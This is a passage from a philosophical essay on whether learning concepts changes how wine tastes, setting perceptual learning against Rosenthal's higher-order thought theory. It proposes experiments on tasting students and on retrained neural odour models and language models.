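The result fits best with the view that concepts of the world can alter perception, as *rabbit* does when someone looks at the duck-rabbit. But the new words may have affected how participants sang the tone back and not how they heard it. The result doesn't show improved discrimination, because a listener who produces every tone slightly too low beside a thick line hasn't become better at telling tones apart. The effect also appeared soon after the lesson and may have faded, in which case it would not count as perceptual learning. Nor is it what Rosenthal's argument requires, because *thick* is here a concept of tones,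 and the change showed up in performance instead of in reports of what hearing the tones was like.

### Bach and Smith on learning to taste

Kent Bach doubts that knowledge adds much to the taste of wine. He argues that people with normal colour vision can distinguish millions of colours without training, since "you just have to look", and he sees no reason why flavours should be different. Novices who drink a great wine may be unable to say anything useful about it, but in a passage quoted by Food and Wine Aesthetics, he suggests that it may taste as wonderful to them as to an expert.

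In *The Objectivity of Tastes and Tasting*, the philosopher Barry Smith argues that people have to learn to taste. He thinks the flavours are in the wine for anyone to find, but finding them takes skill. A novice takes a quick sniff, swallows, and registers an overall impression. An experienced taster smells the wine while it is still and again after swirling it, breathes out through the nose to bring back the aromas, and returns to the glass to check one thing at a time. A novice who tastes none of what the expert describes therefore has no good reason to deny that it is there.

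Bach and Smith disagree less than this suggests. Goode reports that Bach, in his 2004 talk, assumed the drinkers he was discussing already had practical tasting skills, and Bach says elsewhere that there is no substitute for experience. Smith thinks that a person with no analytic skill can recognize a great wine at the first sip, and that most wine lovers remember when this happened to them.

They disagree about whether facts about wine can change its taste for someone who already knows how to taste. Smith's example is Viognier, a white grape whose wines have a slight bitterness. A drinker expecting something like Chardonnay may dislike it. Smith thinks the wine tastes different to the drinker once they know that the bitterness is part of its typical apricot-kernel flavour.

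The data support Smith's claim that people can learn to taste, and Bach's claim that tasting matters more than facts. The Dutch students knew nearly all the answers on the quiz at the start, yet their imagery became more vivid only after months of tasting. The culinary students' improvement also weakens Bach's comparison with colour, at least for smell. Neither study tested anything like the Viognier example. The Dutch students' early lead in imagery is uncertain, but their knowledge may have helped produce it before the course began.

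Experimenters could test that example by telling only some of the drinkers the fact about apricot kernels before everyone tasted the same Viogniers. They could also measure how well the drinkers detected unexpected flavours, since Bach points out that knowing what to expect may make a subtle but untypical feature harder to notice. Attentional weighting predicts the same effect. If the informed drinkers became worse at detecting an unexpected flavour, the fact would have changed more than their opinion of the wine.

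### Separating vocabulary from tasting

The main gap in this research is that few studies teach vocabulary and provide exposure separately while measuring both discrimination and reported experience. For example, Gozde Filiz and colleagues followed Canadian sommelier students who, according to PsyPost, had 1,200 hours of training and 905 hours of work in 18 months. Nobody could work out which of those hours the students spent learning concepts and which they spent practising perception.

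A better experiment would randomly assign novices to four groups. One would learn a tasting vocabulary, one would repeatedly taste a set of wines, one would do both, and one would do neither. Everyone would take the same tests before the training, just after it, and some weeks later.

The vocabulary group would have to learn the words without tasting the test wines. Students can learn what *astringent* means from strong tea, and other terms from vanilla extract and oak shavings. Since the higher-order account is about concepts of one's own states, they would also practise applying the words to their own sensations, for example by thinking "I am having an astringent taste" as they drink the tea.

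The exposure group would taste the test wines in threes and try to pick the odd one out, learning after each attempt whether they were right. The experimenters could have them silently repeat a string of digits to keep them from inventing names for the wines. This might also distract them from the wine, so some tasters should instead hold a visual pattern in mind, which is about as distracting but leaves them free to use words. Groups that do not taste the wines would spend the same time on unrelated drinks.

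The experimenters would measure discrimination with the odd-one-out test. To measure experience, they would ask participants how different two wines tasted, without telling them which pairs came from the same bottle. The perceptual learning and higher-order thought accounts predict different patterns of results.

| Training | Higher-order account | Perceptual learning with a first-order theory |
|---|---|---|
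| Neither | No change | No change |
| Vocabulary only | The wines seem more different, but discrimination stays the same | Little change, unless the words redirect attention |
| Exposure only | Discrimination improves, but the wines may not seem more different | Discrimination improves and the wines seem more different |
| Both | The wines seem more different than after exposure alone | About the same as after exposure alone |

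The groups that received only one kind of training matter most. People can learn to distinguish two odours without learning any words, as they did after electric shocks. But it is not known whether two wines would seem more different to them after such learning, or only once they had concepts for the difference.

The experiment would have to be large. If vocabulary changes ratings of difference by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, the experimenters would need about 32 people in each group, or 128 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. To find out whether vocabulary has that effect only in people who have also tasted the wines, they would need about 125 in each group, or 500 in total. Croijmans and colleagues' training study analysed fewer than 60 people.

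Recruiting that many people would be easier if they could train at home. *Olfactory bulb volume changes following olfactory training in normosmic individuals* (2026) describes a pilot study that assigned 77 people with a normal sense of smell to one of two training schedules or to a control group. The training groups sniffed bottles of eucalyptus, lavender, mint and lemon twice a day for three months. A similar routine could provide the exposure, but with less familiar odours, because most people already have names for mint and lemon.

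## What each account predicts when an AI system is retrained

Even a careful experiment on wine students can only partly separate the effects of words from those of tasting. Such effects are easier to separate in an artificial neural network, because an engineer can retrain one part while keeping the rest fixed, and can inspect the network's internal states before and after. If the higher-order and perceptual learning accounts apply to such systems at all, they disagree about which part has to change.

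### Embeddings as quality spaces

An image network starts with a list of numbers for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and typically outputs zero if the total is negative. The outputs form a new list, which the next layer processes in the same way. Engineers call the list at a given layer an embedding of the image. The final layer, or readout, turns the last embedding into an answer such as "dog". Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors. An odour model can work the same way, starting with chemical measurements instead of pixels.

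The distance between two embeddings is a natural measure of how similarly the network responds to two inputs. Neuroscientists make a similar comparison in brains, as Fleming and Shea describe. They record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces, measure how far apart the patterns are, and check whether those distances match people's judgments of how similar the stimuli seem. If such distances can map a person's quality space, perhaps distances between embeddings can map a network's.

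The map depends on how one measures distance. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose an odour model gives a pear the embedding (3, 4), an apple (4, 3) and a stronger-smelling pear (6, 8). In a straight line, the first pear is 1.4 from the apple and 5 from the stronger pear, so it seems more like the apple. Cosine distance, another common measure, compares only the directions of the embeddings. It puts the first pear 0.04 from the apple and 0 from the stronger pear, so the first pear now seems more like the stronger pear.

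Distances between embeddings can also change without changing what the network does. An engineer could multiply the first number in every embedding by ten and divide the readout's weight for that number by ten. The network would give the same answers, though many of its embeddings would be much farther apart. According to quality-space theory, its qualities would be the same, because it would still distinguish the same smells.

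Rosenthal would therefore start from just noticeable differences and measure the similarity of two qualities by how many such steps separate the stimuli. He accepts maps based on overall similarity only as a practical shortcut. But just noticeable differences are hard to define for a network. An ordinary network always produces the same embedding for the same input, so even a tiny difference between two inputs usually leaves a trace that a new readout could detect. If that counted as discrimination, the network would already discriminate almost everything, and training could hardly refine its qualities. The test has to be whether the network can tell stimuli apart using its own readout and realistically noisy inputs.

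A network also has a different embedding at every layer. Brains present the same problem. Fleming and Shea note that researchers can decode colours from activity in both the primary visual cortex and V4, a later area, but only the distances between activity patterns in V4 match how similar the colours look to people.

Resemblance to a brain also doesn't show that a network's map is the right one. Fleming and Shea cite work that found brain-like geometry in the early layers of trained networks. But in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), a single pass through the training images under standard training reduced the match between a network's similarity structure and that of the human primary visual cortex by 90 per cent. Untrained networks often match that area as well as trained ones do. If this match determined a network's visual qualities, the network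 would lose most of them as it learned to recognize objects, which would be a strange conclusion.

Even a perfect map might not show mental qualities. The mercury levels in a thermometer also form an orderly space, with 20 degrees closer to 21 than to 30. Someone who doubts that networks perceive anything can accept the map but deny that it shows qualities of perceptual states. Byrne, who denies that even people have mental qualities, could say that the map shows only which differences in the world the network registers.

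### Which layers change

In 2018, Wenliang and Seitz took a network that already recognized objects and trained it to judge the orientation of patterns. According to *Visual Sensation and Perception Computational Models for Deep Learning* (2021), the network reproduced important results from human perceptual learning. For example, its learning was more specific to the trained conditions when the task demanded more precision.

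Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, offer an explanation. In standard training, an error signal travels down from the answer while activity travels up from the input. The amount by which a layer's weights change is proportional to the product of the two:

change at a layer ∝ error signal from above × activity from below

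If either is zero, the layer does not change. Suppose two stimuli differ only in a fine detail that the first layer discards. The higher layers do not receive that detail, so they cannot learn to use it until the first layer learns to pass it on.

Bindra and Panwar illustrate this with a small simulated network of four levels. They trained it to discriminate two stimuli at one location, then tested it at another. In the easiest task, the higher levels already represented the whole difference between the stimuli. The bottom level accounted for 25 per cent of the change in weights, an equal share among the four levels, and the learning transferred completely. In the hardest task, the higher levels represented none of the difference. The bottom level's share rose to 87 per cent, and none of the learning transferred. When they let only the top level learn, the network failed the hardest tasks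 altogether.

The simulation shows how difficulty could determine both where learning happens and how far it transfers. But the researchers made the fine detail different at each location, so learning about it could not have transferred. The network was also linear, unlike the networks engineers use to recognize images.

A study of a more realistic network seems to contradict the simulation. Volk, Pack and Bakhtiari (2026), in *The curriculum effect in visual learning*, trained an object-recognition network to judge small rotations of a striped pattern. The readout weights changed about 200 times as much as the weights between the feature layers. When the researchers froze the feature layers, the network behaved the same way and generalized to the same extent. With only the readout learning, harder tasks still led to worse transfer, as they do in people.

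The results are compatible because Volk and colleagues connected every layer directly to the readout, so details that the higher layers discarded could still reach it from the lower ones. In Bindra and Panwar's simulation, the top level received only what the levels below passed on. In both brains and networks, then, whether a better readout is enough depends on which signals can reach it.

Poor transfer therefore also does not reveal which layers have changed. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) found that people who practised recognizing objects in visual noise improved specifically with the categories they had practised. They may have acquired better features for those categories or learned to use their existing features better.

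### Stretching distances and shrinking variation

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception: A Groundwork for Deep Learning*, examined how learning categories changes embeddings. They used series of inputs that change gradually from one category to another, and measured the cosine distance between the embeddings of neighbouring items. After training, these distances were larger near the category boundary than within a category. The effect was stronger in deeper layers, closer to the output, and was sometimes absent in the first layer.

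They explain this with a formula for how badly an embedding serves the task of sorting:

cost ∝ average of (uncertainty about the category ÷ sensitivity of the embedding)

Here uncertainty means how quickly the probable category changes with a small change in the input, which is greatest near the boundary. Suppose uncertainty is 9 near the boundary and 1 elsewhere, and the network has 4 units of sensitivity to divide between the two regions. Dividing each region's uncertainty by its sensitivity and adding the results gives 9/2 + 1/2 = 5 for an equal split. Three units near the boundary and one elsewhere give 9/3 + 1/1 = 4, the lowest possible total. A network that learns to sort well should therefore become most sensitive near the boundary. The people who learned to sort Goldstone's squares also improved most at the boundary.

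In their theory, sensitivity (d′) to a small difference between inputs is proportional to the square root of the embedding's sensitivity, so d′ doubles where the embedding's sensitivity quadruples. Cosine distance is only a proxy for the embedding's sensitivity and can miss an improvement.

In *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models*, Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues (2025) trained a network to judge which way a pattern was tilted when visual noise partly obscured it. After training, the average embeddings of the two tilts were no farther apart than before in any of the network's five layers, and they were slightly closer together in the first two. But the embeddings varied less from one noisy image to the next, and the last three layers distinguished the tilts better. The same kind of change explained learning in human brain scans and in recordings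 from monkeys' V4.

To find out whether training has refined the network's quality space, one has to measure d′. From average distances alone, an engineer would have concluded that the space was no finer than before.

### Retraining only the readout

An odour model might be unable to tell two oaked wines apart. Its feature layers turn readings from chemical sensors into an embedding, and its readout turns the embedding into the name of a wine. A separate self-monitoring part receives the same embedding and labels the model's own state, for example as "vanilla-like". Any prediction about this model's experience assumes that the model meets a given theory's requirements for consciousness, which present odour models may not come close to doing.

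Suppose the engineer first freezes everything except the readout and trains it to name the two wines correctly. This resembles the reweighting explanation of human perceptual learning. Bindra and Panwar cite 2026 recordings from macaques that fit this explanation. After the animals learned to tell objects apart, most of the change seemed to lie beyond the visual area that represents objects.

The resemblance to attentional weighting is weaker, because learning to sort squares also helped people compare them, which is a different task. By contrast, training the odour model's readout to name wines would not improve its other answers, such as how strong a smell is, unless those answers depended on the same weights.

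If the model learns to distinguish the wines through changes to its readout alone, both wines still produce exactly the same embeddings as before. Quality-space theory predicts that the model has nevertheless gained a difference in quality, provided nothing it did had distinguished the wines before. But if the quality space is defined by positions among embeddings, no quality has changed.

First-order theorists would disagree about whether the model's experience changes. Those whom Fleming and Shea call "localist" hold that experience depends on activity within the sensory system, so they should predict no change if the feature layers are the model's sensory system. If the model has beliefs, Tye could predict that it becomes conscious of the difference between the wines, because its perception can now affect what it believes about them. On higher-order thought theory, the experience stays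 the same because the self-monitoring part receives the same embeddings and labels them as before.

The engineer can confirm that the embeddings are identical and measure whether the model names the wines more accurately. Testing the model's other answers before training would also help. If its ratings of strength already differed reliably between the two wines, quality-space theory implies that the difference in quality existed before training.

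### Retraining the feature layers

In the second intervention, the engineer retrains the feature layers and leaves the readout and the self-monitoring part alone. If the wines' embeddings overlapped before and are distinct afterwards, the model has gone through something like differentiation. Retraining could also produce the other kinds of perceptual learning. If it stretches a whole dimension, such as tannin, the change is closer to attentional weighting. If a unit that responded to vanilla alone now responds only to vanilla and toast together, the change is closer to unitization.

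However, Goldstone's test for unitization relies on response times, so it would not work on this model. An ordinary network performs the same number of steps for every input, no matter how familiar. The engineer would instead have to check whether any unit responds to the combination but not to its parts.

The distinction between features and readout is also partly a matter of convention, because each feature layer reads out the layer below it. Which kind of retraining does more damage to old skills depends on the lesson, so the damage is not a reliable way to tell them apart. When Bindra and Panwar taught an image network an additional response to pictures it already knew, retraining only the readout did not change how it sorted pictures among the old categories. Letting every layer change reduced its accuracy on those categories by about 15 percentage points. They trained another network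 on 20 successive lessons that attached existing labels to further images. Retraining only the readout then reduced accuracy on the original task by 42 points, compared with 10 points for retraining a single intermediate layer.

According to quality-space theory, the model's qualities become finer if retraining lets it discriminate more wines, regardless of how its embeddings have moved. If retraining rotated all the embeddings together, like a map turned on a table, and the model still discriminated exactly as before, its qualities would be the same.

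A localist predicts finer experience, because the sensory states now differ. On Rosenthal's theory, experience becomes finer only if the self-monitoring part labels the two wines differently, and it may still give both the same label as before. It may also apply the wrong label, because it learned its labels from the old embeddings. If toasted oak now produces roughly the embedding that vanilla used to produce, the self-monitoring part will label the state "vanilla-like", and on Rosenthal's theory the model will experience toasted oak as vanilla. On Gennaro's version, a complete mismatch between the label and the sensory state would leave the model with no conscious experience of the smell.

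Lean higher-order theories predict neither error. They imply that the model's experience would follow its new sensory states, as long as the higher-order part still classified those states as reliable.

To separate these predictions, the engineer would measure d′ for the two wines at every layer and check whether the labels for the model's own states had changed. If d′ rose but the labels stayed the same, localist and lean theories would predict a change in experience, but Rosenthal's theory would not.

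### Teaching the model finer categories for its own states

The third intervention is the closest an engineer can get to the case in Rosenthal's argument from wine. The engineer freezes the feature layers and readout, then trains the self-monitoring part to use thirty labels instead of five. No form of perceptual learning corresponds to this, because the model's perception of wine does not change.

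The objection that *oaky* is a concept of the wine and not of tasting it also applies here. A part that labels embeddings "vanilla-like" may just be a second readout that classifies wines. To train it to track the model's states, the engineer could sometimes produce the vanilla embedding artificially when there is no vanilla in front of the sensors, which a wine teacher cannot do with a student. A part trained to be right about the wine should learn to disregard these cases if it can detect them, while one trained to be right about the model's state should report them.

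Passing the test would not make the labels concepts, because the model might still be unable to reason with them. Rosenthal's theory would apply only if the self-monitoring part represented something like "I am now having a vanilla-like smell" and the rest of the system could reason from that representation.

If the model met that condition, Rosenthal's theory would predict finer experience with no change in mental qualities. Localist theories would predict no change in either. Tye might allow a change if the new labels gave the sensory states new effects on the model's beliefs about the wine. Lean higher-order theories also predict no change, so higher-order theorists would disagree about the third intervention.

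Fleming and Shea place Hakwan Lau's theory, called perceptual reality monitoring, between the full-content and lean versions. On this theory, a higher-order mechanism classifies each sensory signal as reflecting the outside world or not, and refers to each sensory state by an index, somewhat like an entry in a library catalogue. What an experience is like depends on how similar its index is to the others. Thirty arbitrary labels would add nothing to the experience, because label 17 is no more like label 18 than it is like label 3. Labels could change the experience if similar states had similar labels.

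The model's accuracy with wine should stay exactly the same, which the engineer can verify. The engineer can also measure how much of the variation in the embeddings the new labels capture, and check whether the distances between labels match the distances between embeddings.

| What the engineer retrains | Qualities, on quality-space theory | Experience, on a first-order theory | Experience, on Rosenthal's theory |
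|---|---|---|---|
| The readout | Finer if nothing the model did had distinguished the wines before | Unchanged on a localist theory; perhaps finer on Tye's | Unchanged |
| The feature layers | Finer if the model discriminates better | Finer | Finer only if the self-monitoring part registers the new differences |
| The self-monitoring part | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the labels affect beliefs about the wine | Finer |

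Quality-space theory has no column for experience because it makes no prediction about experience. Rosenthal says that one can accept the theory without any higher-order theory, or combine it with a different explanation of how things come to appear to someone. Anyone who does either can use the theory's predictions about qualities and leave the question of experience open.

### Whether the model could have experiences at all

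In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) propose assessing AI systems against a list of "indicators", features that a conscious system should have according to one scientific theory or another. They assume for the sake of argument that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Their 2025 update, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, uses the indicators to raise or lower confidence that a particular system is conscious, rather than as a pass-or-fail test.

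Recurrent processing theory, a first-order theory, holds that perception becomes conscious when later stages of sensory processing send signals back to earlier ones. Its indicators of consciousness are this feedback and organized, integrated representations of a scene. In a simple odour model, signals travel in one direction only, so on this theory the model has no experiences for retraining to refine, however much its feature layers improve.

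Four indicators come from higher-order theories. The first is perception that involves top-down signals or noise, so that the system has to determine which signals are reliable. The second is a monitoring process that separates reliable perceptual states from noise. The third is a general system that uses the results of this monitoring to form beliefs and choose actions. The fourth is a smooth and sparse code, in which similar stimuli produce similar activity and only a few units are active at once. This code is meant to provide a quality space.

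The self-monitoring part of the odour model fits these indicators less well than one might expect. It can divide the model's states into thirty kinds without distinguishing a reliable state from a noisy one. A single reliability score for each embedding would come closer to meeting the second indicator, though it would contain no concept of any smell. The indicators reflect Lau's theory more than Rosenthal's, so a system could score well on them without having the kind of thought that Rosenthal requires.

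Theorists also disagree about how demanding the requirements for consciousness are. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that Lau co-wrote a 2017 article about potentially conscious cars. Integrated information theory, which neither side in the wine dispute relies on, implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious.

Rosenthal has proposed a behavioural test for consciousness in animals, which cannot report their experiences. If an animal fails to respond to a change in a picture but another test shows that its visual system registered the change, he thinks the best explanation is that the animal perceived the change unconsciously but not consciously. That would show that animals of its kind also perceive things consciously. But a network could pass this test if it had one readout that detects only large changes and another that detects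 small ones, since some changes would affect only the second. This would not be a good reason to conclude that the network is conscious. The test works only if there is already reason to think that the missing response normally expresses awareness, as there may be with a chimpanzee.

Retraining a network therefore lets researchers control the possible causes more cleanly than a wine course does, but it doesn't provide the main evidence about the effect, which is a student's report that the wine tastes different. Most people will take that report seriously. For the odour model, an engineer can measure everything in the table except the two columns about experience.

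### Expert descriptions from a language model

Training a language model on expert tasting notes would make its descriptions of wine richer. Before training, it might describe a Barolo as "dry and strong", and afterwards as having firm tannins with notes of tar and rose. This resembles the change that wine students describe, but a model trained only on text learns that writers who mention Barolo often mention tar and roses, without ever receiving a signal from a wine.

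Each account can explain the new descriptions. The model's embeddings for "tar" and "rose" may have moved apart, which would be like perceptual learning, but of words rather than smells. The model may have acquired finer categories for its own states. Or retraining may have changed only the last steps of producing text. Bindra and Panwar cite a 2026 study by Luo and colleagues, which found that language models forget at two speeds during fine-tuning. Changes in output suppressed old behaviour quickly, while the underlying representations drifted slowly. If learning follows the same pattern, a short course of training could give a model an expert's vocabulary before its representations had changed much.

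Direct claims about experience are no easier to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* describes a study that applied a kind of lie detector to the internal activity of language models. The detector classed their claims to be conscious as truthful and their denials as lies. But the models may still have been copying what people write, the article notes, since nearly all human authors describe themselves as conscious and mean it.

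Rosenthal relies on verbal reports only if they are sincere, and a sincere report expresses a thought the speaker has about their own state. A student who has memorized a glossary can write "notes of tar and rose" without having such a thought, and so can a critic who describes a wine from memory of the grape. A language model's fluent description is no better evidence than theirs until someone shows that it depends on the state it seems to describe.

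An engineer could begin to test this by connecting the language model to the odour model, so that it receives an embedding of each wine. One copy would train on tasting notes paired with the right wines, and another on the same notes paired with wines at random. Both would probably write equally rich descriptions, which would confirm that richness doesn't reveal what has changed inside. Only the first copy's descriptions should let a reader identify the wine, as experts' descriptions do. But this would show only that the descriptions track the wine, which an ordinary readout can also do. To test whether they track the system's own states, the engineer would have to create an embedding artificially, with no wine at the sensors, and see whether the system described the smell as something it was having or as something in the glass.
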